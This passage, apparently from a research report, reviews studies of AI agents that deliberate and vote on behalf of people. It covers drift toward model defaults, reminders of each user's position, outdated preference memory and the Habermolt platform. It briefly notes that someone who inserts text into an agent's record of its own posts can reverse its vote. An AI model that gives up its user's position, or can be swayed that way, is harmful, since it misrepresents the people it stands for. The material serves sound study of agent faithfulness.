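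These results also suggest that agents don't always drift towards the model's default stance. When GPT-6-sol was told nothing about whom it was speaking for, it almost always put the switch to renewable energy ahead of defences against floods and heat waves. With the Korean profiles, it almost always chose the defences, and the balanced rooms also ended up favouring them. On that question, agents moved towards the position the model wrote for most of the personas, which was the opposite of its default stance. In Ruth's building, agents could likewise be pulled towards the model's idea of a typical flat owner.

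On a different task, how much agents influenced one another depended on whether the model was in chat or reasoning mode, a setting that most users never see. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 real groups that had tried to solve a logic puzzle, with each agent starting from one participant's answer. When a DeepSeek model ran in chat mode, 87% of the groups reached full agreement, but only 31% did when the agents couldn't see one another's messages. In the same model's reasoning mode, hiding the messages lowered agreement only from 100% to 91%.

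The agents also agreed more often than the people did. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. But 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer when Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words. About a fifth of the people in the full set of groups never posted anything, while the agents almost always did, so an agent also changes the discussion when it speaks up for someone who would have stayed silent.

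### Reminding an agent of its position

Jang and colleagues reduced the movement by adding one line to the prompt, in the first round only, telling the agent which side it supported. The table shows how many agents had changed sides by the end.

| Model | No reminder | One-line reminder | Reminder, but own posts hidden at the final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
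| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The last column helps explain how the reminder works. The agent writes a first post that supports its side, reads that post in later rounds and stays consistent with it. When the researchers hid the agent's own posts before asking for its final position, much of the movement came back. Hiding the posts of another agent on the same side had no such effect. A personal agent could also lose access to its own posts if a long thread no longer fits into its prompt, or if it hands the final vote to a helper agent that hasn't read the thread. Repeating the user's position just before the vote would be a simple precaution.

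But the reminder helps an agent keep whatever position it contains, right or wrong. When the researchers assigned sides to the agents instead of using the agents' own answers, the reminder still kept between 73% and 99% of them on their assigned side, depending on the model. If Ruth's agent has misread her from the start, a reminder will preserve the mistake.

Ruth would also struggle to spot drift by reading the minutes. When two other models scored the quality of the GPT-6-sol discussions, those in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points. An agent can engage politely with every argument whether or not its position changes.

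Agents also rely heavily on the record of what they have already said. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving each agent an argument against its current position and varying only the label for the argument's source. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% changed sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous turn, compared with 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to a fellow participant. Across the six models, between 81% and 93% of agents changed sides when the argument was labelled as their own, whereas a person would object that they had never said it. Anyone who can insert text into an agent's record of its own posts may therefore be able to reverse its vote, and a software error that attributes posts to the wrong participant could do the same.

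Training is another possible remedy. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing subjects such as euthanasia and the quality of the news. Participants privately rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 6 before and after the discussion. The researchers built an AI twin of each participant from their demographic details, their opening opinion and their reasons for it. In the human groups, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 points during the discussion. With twins running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it fell by 0.34, or by 0.06 after the researchers fine-tuned the model on other groups' discussions.

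One participant started at "certainly disagree" on whether the mainstream news does a good job, and still called it very biased in the last round. The participant's AI twin without fine-tuning said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned twin stayed at 1 (certainly disagree). Overall, fine-tuning brought the groups' behaviour much closer to that of humans, but errors remained in predicting how individuals' opinions changed.

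Chuang and colleagues also found that the twins moved towards their partners' views more strongly than people did. The twins may have been too easily persuaded, although that would seem to contradict the low weight that Jang and colleagues' agents gave to fellow participants. Drift towards the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, because an agent at one end almost always has a partner closer to the middle.

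### A nuclear debate replayed

Jang and colleagues also compared their agents with a real group, a panel of citizens that South Korea convened in 2017 to advise on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of discussion.

The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel in age, sex and initial opinions. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

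| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

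The panel's support for resuming construction barely moved in the final session, while the simulated groups' support moved by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended. The models could give the real poll's result when asked directly, but their agents still reached the opposite one. When the agents wrote alone instead of debating, the results were again similar, within nine points of those from the debates.

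Much of the gap existed before any discussion, with five of the six models starting significantly above or below the panel. The information then raised the panel's support for resuming by about two points but lowered support in five of the six models. A single measurement could be misleading. For example, Qwen 3.8 Flash's agents were only two points from the panel after the information stage, because they had started with a large error and then moved far in the opposite direction.

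Reminding each agent of its respondent's real first answer brought the final figures closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, mostly because the agents took whichever side was given in the reminder. Among agents whose reminder contradicted the position they had reached after reading the summaries, at least 88% ended on the reminder's side.

Although the total stayed flat, similar numbers of people on the panel may have switched in each direction. The share who were undecided also fell from about 36% at first to 3% at the end. Because the organisers never released individual answers from the later surveys, the comparison tests only whether agents reproduce a group's overall movement, not whether any one agent moved as its person did.

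The simulation also lacked the real event's expert presentations, questions and moderators, and each profile listed only age, sex, province, occupation and party. Ruth's agent has a year of notes and could ask her about the reactors before the debate, which would give it more information about her views. Park and colleagues found that richer profiles make twins less like a generic model, which is a reason to expect less drift from such an agent. But the twins in *DEBATE* had their users' opinions and reasons on the question under discussion and still converged too much, so a better profile may not be enough to prevent this.

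### Why some agents hardly move

Other experiments found that agents rarely changed position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had small groups of recent models debate 50 political and social questions. Each agent's last answer matched its first in 92% to 97% of cases. However, these agents had no personas, so they started at their models' default stances and could not drift toward them. They could also see their initial answers throughout the debate, which probably worked like Jang and colleagues' reminder.

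The agents' stated agreement changed far more than their answers did. When Qian told them to look for common ground, between 71% and 96% of their replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, but only 10% to 19% did when they were told to test each other's positions hard. If Ruth's agent writes "I strongly agree" under a neighbour's post, the neighbour may wrongly conclude that it will vote for the heat pump.

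*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) contrasts even more sharply with the early work. In 1,320 simulated discussions on the topics of real citizens' assemblies, groups of agents without personas started with about a third of the diversity of human groups. The humans' views came closer together during discussion, while the agents' views moved very slightly apart. Flechtner then built personas from clusters of real participants' answers and ran 60 more discussions. These agents came to agree more about which considerations mattered, but not about which policies they preferred. The human participants had come to agree more on both, especially on policies.

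Those agents seem to have taken in one another's reasons without changing which course of action they preferred. Their profiles described values on the topic under discussion, which may be why their preferences changed less than those of Taubenfeld and colleagues' partisan agents. But the trial covered only three topics and two models.

Whether agents answer simultaneously or in turn also affects how much their positions move. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 also tended to conform to what others had already said. A chair who collects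 first reactions simultaneously could therefore get a different result from one who asks each agent in turn.

Social ties can also lead an agent to abandon its position. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents mostly kept their assigned sides over five turns of debate. When the researchers added a social relationship between the agents, several models switched sides almost every time. Ruth might well give way to the neighbour who looks after her daughter, but an agent that always gave way would do so more often than she would.

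Agents may also yield to people more than people yield to them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared how far people and chatbots moved in discussions with each other. The chatbots' stated positions moved by about 1.2 points on the rating scale, mostly towards the human's side, while the people's moved by about 0.12, too little to distinguish from no change. If some owners attend a meeting in person and others send agents, the agents could move away from their absent owners' positions and towards those of the people present.

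There is some evidence that agents can respond to information in the right direction. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat experiments in which human groups had made foreign-policy decisions. One experiment described the same choice in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The experimental change, such as this rewording, moved human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. The original experiments were published in 2022, so their results may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Matching the average reaction also doesn't mean that the simulation correctly predicted which individuals would react.

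### A legislature of student agents

According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the teachers of the Stanford class put the students' agents into a simulated legislature to vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens of play currency, which it could offer other agents in return for their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote whatever the agent wrote afterwards. Students could follow their own agents' reasoning on a private screen but couldn't redirect or overrule the agents.

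One agent voted against its student's preferences on all three proposals and gave no clear reason. Ordinary errors could explain this. The class's agents had matched 62% of their students' votes in the earlier test. If errors were independent, each agent would have had about a 5.5% chance (0.38³) of getting all three proposals wrong, and the chance of this happening to at least one of thirty agents would have been about 82%.

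During the session, another agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. A faulty starting position can't explain a switch. The student suspected that she hadn't given the agent enough personality to defend her position under pressure. The agent may have had her opinion but no information about how strongly she held it, which a list of yes-or-no answers would not have shown.

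A third agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said he would have wanted this. A test that counts matching votes would treat the sale as an error, although this agent may have represented its student better than any other agent did. It may also have been lucky, since many other agents spent tokens bribing agents that already agreed with them.

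The tokens had no value outside the game. The article describes a single session and doesn't compare it with one in which the same agents voted without talking or trading, so it can't show how many votes the interaction changed.

### Holding firm or listening to reasons

Fixing an agent to its starting position would stop it drifting, but people's opinions also change during discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), talking with others narrowed the spread of participants' opinions in every condition, including the control group. If an engineer at the meeting settles Ruth's worry about the heat pump's noise, an agent that keeps saying no misrepresents her, as would one that said yes merely because it had written three posts about comfort.

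Moving is the riskier choice unless the agent is good at it. Suppose that every agent starts with the right position and that the discussion would change 20% of the owners' minds. Agents that never move misrepresent that 20%. Agents that change sides half the time, regardless of who would really be persuaded, misrepresent 50%. More generally, let $s$ be the share of people whose minds would change. Let $h$ be the share of those people whose agents change as well, and $f$ the share of everyone else whose agents change anyway. Then

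$$\text{share misrepresented} = s(1-h) + (1-s)f$$

This is lower than $s$, the figure for agents that never move, only if $(1-s)f < sh$, which means that more than half of the agents' changes must be ones that their users would also have made. If 20% of people would change their minds, an agent has to be more than four times as likely to move when its user would as when its user wouldn't. None of the experiments described here shows agents doing that.

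Fixed agents have a different weakness. Their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that 66 of the 120 owners oppose the pump and 54 favour it. At the meeting, someone announces a government grant that would persuade 15 of the opponents, so the owners would now approve it by 69 to 51. Fixed agents can't change their positions in response to the discussion, so they reject the pump by 66 to 54, even though 105 of the 120 vote as their owners would.

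Asking the user avoids part of the problem. The agent could keep Ruth's recorded position, note the engineer's point and ask her in the morning whether it changes her view. This would work on a forum that stays open for a week, but not in a meeting that votes the same evening. For a meeting, Ruth could attach conditions to her position, such as "no, unless it's quiet from my bedroom". The agent could then respond only to the facts she has already said would matter to her.

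An agent acting as her trustee would have more freedom, because it could accept an argument she hadn't anticipated if the argument bore on her interests. But the sealed monologues suggest that an agent can talk itself into a new position, and its reasons would then look much the same as those of an agent that had learned something.

### An experiment to separate persuasion from drift

Having an agent reason alone, without seeing anyone else's messages, can show that its position would have moved without the discussion, but not whether the person it represents would have changed their mind. To test that, researchers have to present the same arguments to people and their agents.

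Researchers could interview several hundred people about a topic, build an agent for each person, and privately record both their positions. They would then randomly assign each person-agent pair to read either real arguments or neutral text of the same length. The person and the agent would read the same text, and the person would not see the agent's reaction. Both would then privately state their positions again. The neutral text is necessary for people as well as agents, because people also give different answers when asked twice.

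If agents change position after neutral text as well as after arguments, the change is drift. It is also drift if agents change position after real arguments but do so equally often whether or not their own users were persuaded. If the agents were legitimately persuaded, arguments would move the agents of people who were themselves persuaded, in the same direction as those people, and would have little effect on the other agents.

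The test would be sharper if it included arguments that should matter only to certain people. The location of a heat pump, for example, matters most to owners whose bedrooms face it. A faithful agent would respond to an argument about location when representing those owners and ignore it when representing the rest. The researchers could also run every agent on two models with different default stances. If an agent takes opposite sides on the two models after reading the same profile and arguments, the model has determined its position.

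*DEBATE* already contains part of this experiment. In one version, the twins read the real messages their human counterparts had read, and made smaller errors than when they generated the whole discussion themselves. The study has no comparison group of people who read something neutral, and the twins' profiles contain little beyond demographic details and an opening opinion.

People sometimes change sides for poor reasons, such as wanting the meeting to end, so even an agent that matches their reactions perfectly may not represent them well. The researchers should ask each person again a week later. If Ruth has returned to her original position by then, an agent that copied her change of mind during the meeting will have cast a vote she no longer supports.

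## Tests of whether agents keep up when people change

People also change their minds between meetings, often without telling their agents. A profile that was accurate in February can then produce the wrong vote in April, even if the agent never reads an argument.

### How a profile goes out of date

Suppose Ruth's city proposes to build 150 flats on the car park of the hospital where she works, and residents can vote on the plan through their agents on 14 April.

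| Date | What happens | Ruth's view | Agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | After hunting for a parking space before her shift, Ruth types "the last thing we need here is more flats" | Undecided | "Opposes the housing plan" |
| 9 February | She reads the plan and tells the agent she opposes it because staff would lose their parking | Against | "Opposes the housing plan because of staff parking" |
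| 3 March | The hospital moves her to day shifts, and she asks the agent to buy her a bus pass | Her objection no longer applies, but she hasn't thought about the plan again | No change |
| 20 March | A colleague who can't find a home nearby changes her mind, and she doesn't mention it to the agent | In favour | No change |
| 6 April | While asking for help with an email, she says "those homes by the hospital can't come soon enough" | In favour | Second entry: "Wants the homes by the hospital soon" |
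| 14 April | The agent searches its notes for "housing plan", finds only the February entry and votes no | In favour | Both entries |

The agent's position never changed, and it was right for only a few weeks. The agent made an initial error in January, when it treated a complaint about parking as a lasting view. From March it was wrong because Ruth had changed her mind, which is drift. The bus pass was a clue, since the agent already knew that parking was her reason. Her conversation with the colleague left no clue, so the agent could have found out only by asking her. By the day of the vote the notes contained the right answer, but the search returned the February entry instead because it shares the ballot's wording.

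### Changes that nobody states

Researchers can't easily use real chat histories to test whether agents keep up with changing preferences, because nobody records when or why a preference changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) therefore built *HorizonBench* from simulated users. They first set out what each of 360 users wanted over six months, including when it changed, and then had language models write conversations to fit. A single life event, such as a new job, changes between two and five related preferences. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though some later conversations express them.

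One simulated user runs a restaurant and likes comforting stories when she is upset. After a fire, an award and other events, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, and the model has to pick the reply that suits her from five options. One of them is the kind of story she used to like. The benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) contains 4,245 such questions, 59% of them about changed preferences. To answer each one, a model reads a history about as long as a 400-page book.

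To decide how often events should change preferences, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks the participants rated 52 everyday preferences from 1 to 7. They also described something new they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect. For 17.5% of the 470 planned events that went ahead and had complete ratings, two to five of those six ratings changed by at least three points. Some of this change is probably just inconsistency in how people answer the same question two weeks apart, which the calculation doesn't subtract. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

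Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the full history. As a result, the answer that looks most natural on its own is usually wrong.

When the models made a mistake about a changed preference, they chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong options. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 31.1%, or roughly 15% of all its answers about changed preferences. The bias towards old preferences was therefore modest, and most of it came from histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the average was 38.2%. In histories written by the other two models, the averages were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what chance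 would produce. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones.

A smaller test with two newer models is more revealing. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
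|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't help, so its length wasn't the main obstacle, but adding a single sentence from the user helped a great deal. People could usually infer the new preference from the clues. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of the 60 questions they tried.

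When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only ten messages selected by searching the history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A chat about a new job doesn't resemble a request for a pep talk, so a search based on the request can miss it. A search based on a housing ballot could likewise miss a request for a bus pass.

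### Edited notes and searchable archives

An agent that can't reread a user's full history has two main options. It can keep notes that it edits as it learns more, or store every record and search them when needed. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both options with reading the full history. They created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences, which appear, disappear or change between tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. Clues to these preferences are scattered among much irrelevant material in chats and in records of browsing and orders.

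Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 50.3% with the full history, 45.4% with edited notes and 43.0% with a searchable archive. Edited notes beat the archive in 23 of the 27 model set-ups. But when a task counted only if the agent completed it in all four attempts, the archive did better in 25 of the 27. A search of the same archive should return much the same records each time, but an agent that writes its own notes may keep different things, so two residents who had told their agents the same things could end up with opposite votes.

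These scores cover all the tasks, so they don't show how many changed preferences each kind of memory lost. Memory was only part of the problem, because Claude models still averaged only 51.2% when Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the correct current preferences.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used over a million records of how real people reacted to social media posts during 30 days. They traced 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a category of content. In 77% of cases the person kept returning to it. Interest faded in 13%, emerged in 8% and came in a short burst in 1%. An agent that indiscriminately discarded old entries about its user's interests would therefore lose many that still applied.

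Those percentages describe attention rather than opinion. Ruth might stop reading about the housing plan because she has made up her mind. Each "user" in the data also combines the records of about ten people with similar interests, a step taken to protect privacy that probably hides some individual changes.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models stopped using short-term interests that had expired, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases when it used its own edited notes, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0, a memory product that stores facts with their dates in a searchable archive. Edited notes worked much better here than in *HorizonBench*, probably because dropping an interest that has ended is easier than working out what has replaced it.

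Edited notes lose details too. With a limit of roughly 3,000 words, about 17% of the facts GPT-5.5 wrote down were missing from its final notes, and many of the others were reworded. If Ruth had said "yes, provided that night staff can still park", an agent could easily shorten that to "supports the plan".

The wording of a question also affects whether a model notices that a fact is outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice changes that follow from an event, such as a broken leg that rules out cycling to work. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69% of these changes when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 14% when the question assumed it did. A ballot notice that began "You opposed the first draft" could similarly mislead an agent whose user has since changed their mind.

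### How fast opinions change

These benchmarks mostly cover shopping, travel, hobbies and preferred reply styles, so applying their results to votes in politics or organisations is an inference. Agents would probably still find it hard to work out what an event implies, because buying a bus pass hints only indirectly at how someone will vote, just as a broken leg hints only indirectly at how they will commute. Views on such votes may change at a different rate from the preferences in the benchmarks.

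Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly over several years, suggest that many opinions are fairly settled. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two explanations for changes in people's answers to 183 questions in the General Social Survey. Either people update their views when they learn something new, or their views settle early in life and their answers vary around a stable position. The results were mixed but fitted the second explanation somewhat better. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, points out that such conclusions rest on short panels, while growing evidence from longer panels shows changes after major life transitions.

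Some people's views change more than others'. According to Michigan State University, researchers who studied attitudes in the United States and the Netherlands found that most people were relatively stable, especially those who identified strongly with the left or right. The Migration Policy Centre reports, from ten years of British data, that who changes their mind on major political issues isn't random. An agent might therefore need to check with some users more often than others.

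But a stable opinion may not predict a person's other opinions. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) used two panels with over 22,000 people and found no compelling evidence that stable policy opinions were substantially more principled than unstable ones. Even if Ruth had opposed new flats for ten years, her agent couldn't safely treat this as a principle and assume she would also oppose a new school.

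Whether an agent should trust the newest record depends on how much of the change is real. Suppose that each record of Ruth's view contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that her real view has moved since the older of two records by an amount with variance $\delta^2$. Using only the newest record gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Averaging the two gives

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 + \delta^2}{4}$$

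This is smaller whenever $\delta^2 < 2\sigma^2$. If noise typically shifts her answer by one point on a ten-point scale, the older record is worth including unless her real view has typically moved by more than about 1.4 points. A year-old record of her views on taxes or immigration may well be worth including. For a proposal to build on a car park that the city first made in January, an agent should probably give the latest record much more weight.

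*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) comes closer to testing changes of opinion directly. It builds digital twins of 341 participants in an experiment in which people stated a belief, saw what others believed and could then revise their own, over three rounds. The twins had only demographic details and personality scores, far less information than a personal agent has. The experiment also concerns reactions to other people's beliefs, whereas a case like Ruth's bus pass would need a test that follows the same people through events in their lives.

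### What shopping and work chats reveal

If Ruth hadn't mentioned the housing plan, her agent would have had to infer her view of it from a year of errands. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested a similar inference with 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks, mostly for everyday things like writing, coursework and practical advice. Two models then described each student's political views from those chats. Students rated GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models declined to guess far more often about politics than about personality.

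A description such as "moderately liberal" may be accurate but not enough to predict how someone would vote on 150 flats. Reading the descriptions may also have influenced the students' ratings. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that companies already hold enough customer data to build detailed digital twins, but its evidence comes from a long-running survey of the German population that covers far more than purchases.

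Long, unrelated conversations can influence a model's answer. Jain and colleagues asked models to judge everyday disputes in which the person asking had behaved badly. Adding unrelated conversations to the prompt raised the rate at which models found no fault with that person by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. A stored profile of the user raised Gemini's rate by 45 points, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the user's own chats or a profile. The test measured advice rather than votes, but it suggests that an agent with a profile may be quick to agree when its user complains after a bad evening.

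### When the model changes

A company can also replace the model while the profile stays the same. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) gave identical prompts to three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released over about seven months, and the versions expressed significantly different opinions. On at least one topic, the size of the shift depended on whether the prompt specified men, women or neither. An update could therefore change the opinions that some users' agents express more than it changes those of others.

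That model is long out of date, and not every update has such an effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable across two versions. It also warns that evidence of a model's reliability stops applying when a new version comes out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that companies don't always announce changes in a model's behaviour.

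Random variation can look like the effect of an update, but on many current models it is small. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 31 models by asking 30 simulated respondents the same questions 20 times on each model, and 23 of the models were at least as consistent as people who take a survey twice. Smaller models can be less consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.67. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost identical answers each time they received the same profile, while GPT-5.4 mini was less consistent.

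After an update, the new model also has to interpret notes that the old model wrote. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read each other's notes on the same users. GPT-5.5 became worse at leaving out private or irrelevant details, while Gemini became better. A provider could check for such effects by running the old and new models on the same set of past ballots, then notify the users whose votes would change.

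### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Dating each entry does little by itself. Mem0's entries had dates, but GPT-5.5 still used expired interests in half of the cases. Zhang and Ma also found with their pandemic surveys that adding the date to a prompt barely improved predictions of what people thought.

Marking old entries as outdated works better. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that checks related entries whenever new information arrives and labels each one as current, outdated or unknown. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by recognising outdated facts. But the system scored between 32% and 43% when a request depended on an unstated change, as a ballot on the car park would.

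Automatic expiry has weaker support. If most interests persist and many opinions are settled, a fixed time limit would mostly delete entries that are still accurate. It would make more sense for an entry to expire when its reason no longer applies or the proposal changes. The agent would then have to store reasons as well as positions, as Ruth's did in February.

Asking users again has the best support, although the evidence is indirect. In *HorizonBench*, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A fixed rule to ask before every binding vote would be safer than letting the agent decide when to ask. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Claude models scored 46.0% on ordinary personal tasks but 27.4% on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and get it. Waiting for people to update their profiles is also risky, since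 users rarely correct their agents.

The agent should ask the user the ballot question itself and cast the user's answer as the vote. If it instead adds the answer to the user's profile and then works out a vote, it can still vote wrongly. GPT-6 Astra was right only 49% of the time even when told explicitly what had changed.

If Ruth doesn't reply before the vote closes, the agent must either abstain or vote from an old record. Let $p$ be the chance that the record still matches her view on a yes-or-no question. Voting adds a net $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ votes to her side on average, so a record that is 60% likely to be right adds a fifth of a vote. By that measure, voting from even a record this doubtful is slightly better than abstaining.

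The calculation is less reassuring when one event makes many records outdated at once, because the errors push the result in the same direction, as in the heat-pump grant example. If the city revised the housing plan to keep the staff parking, agents whose records predate the change could abstain unless their users replied. This would keep outdated objections out of the count.

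## Observations from systems in public use

Asking users again helps only if they reply. Data from Habermolt, which Low and Duys describe as the first public platform where agents deliberate for people, give some idea of how often users check what their agents have said. When the paper *Habermolt* came out in May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions, about 15 each.

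### From an interview to a group statement

A new user begins by chatting with their agent. Habermolt instructs the agent to keep the conversation casual, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful the person mentions about their values. The agent writes these notes into a free-text memory, which it uses in every deliberation it joins.

The user also sets how often the agent looks for new deliberations. Each time, it goes through the open ones and joins those for which it judges its notes good enough. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting the user. Its instructions require a clear position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, and forbid phrases such as "on the other hand". If the notes give no clear signal, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position. A user who cares about a particular question can instead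 send the agent to the deliberation on it, and the agent first holds a topic interview.

Agents can read everyone's opinions, and any agent can propose a statement the group might agree on. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
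|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban it | Require parental consent | No new law |
| 3 | Require parental consent | No new law | Ban it |
| 2 | No new law | Ban it | Require parental consent |

The ban beats parental consent by 6 to 3, parental consent beats no new law by 7 to 2, and no new law beats the ban by 5 to 4. No option beats both of the others, so none wins outright. The Schulze method therefore also counts indirect wins, and treats a chain of wins as only as strong as its weakest link. The ban beats no new law through parental consent, with links of 6 and 7, so that chain has a strength of 6. This is stronger than no new law's direct win over the ban, which has a strength of 5. The ban's direct win over parental consent has a strength of 6, while the chain from parental consent through no new law to the ban has links of 7 and 5, and so a strength of 5. The ban wins because it is ahead in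 both comparisons.

Kahng and colleagues' result is a reason for caution here, because the Schulze method is one of the rules that can produce the wrong outcome when predictions contain random errors.

A deliberation stays open until its creator closes it, so statements can arrive after most agents have ranked the others. The platform then puts the new statement in the middle of each existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it up or down on a later visit, but the researchers counted one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents rarely or never did. A late statement's result may therefore depend on many rankings from agents that never considered it.

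### Agents that write alike

The researchers had no answers from the users themselves to compare with the agents' opinions, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were to one another. They used *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, each representing the meaning of a text. Two texts score 1 if the directions are identical, and the score falls as the directions diverge.

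The 766 opinions that Habermolt's own agents wrote autonomously had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions written after a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is". Those 36 agents could have said they had no clear position, but evidently didn't.

Nearly all the agents in that deliberation had profiles that the researchers counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about 35 words. An agent with such a short profile would have to rely on its model's default stance for most topics. Across the platform, however, agents with longer profiles wrote opinions that were very slightly more like everyone else's (a rank correlation of 0.15). This fits the evidence from the prediction tests, although people with long profiles may just have more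 in common with one another.

Habermolt users can also connect an OpenClaw agent, which may run on a different model. The 107 opinions from these agents had an average similarity of 0.747, almost the same as for opinions from Habermolt's own agents. The researchers conclude that the similarity probably isn't specific to one model. However, they assume without showing that the outside agents ran on a wider range of models, so the result is tentative.

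Similarity between agents' opinions is only indirect evidence that the agents misrepresent their users. If every agent on Habermolt swapped opinions with another agent in the same deliberation, the average similarity would stay the same, even though many users' agents would be expressing someone else's views. Similar opinions can also be accurate, since people sometimes agree. An agent that made up eccentric opinions at random would score well on diversity without representing its user.

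The comparison with topic interviews also has weaknesses. Users who chose to be interviewed on a topic probably cared about it more than the average user, and may have had more distinctive views before the interview. They may also have picked topics on which people disagree more. With only 33 opinions, a few unusual users or topics could account for much of the difference.

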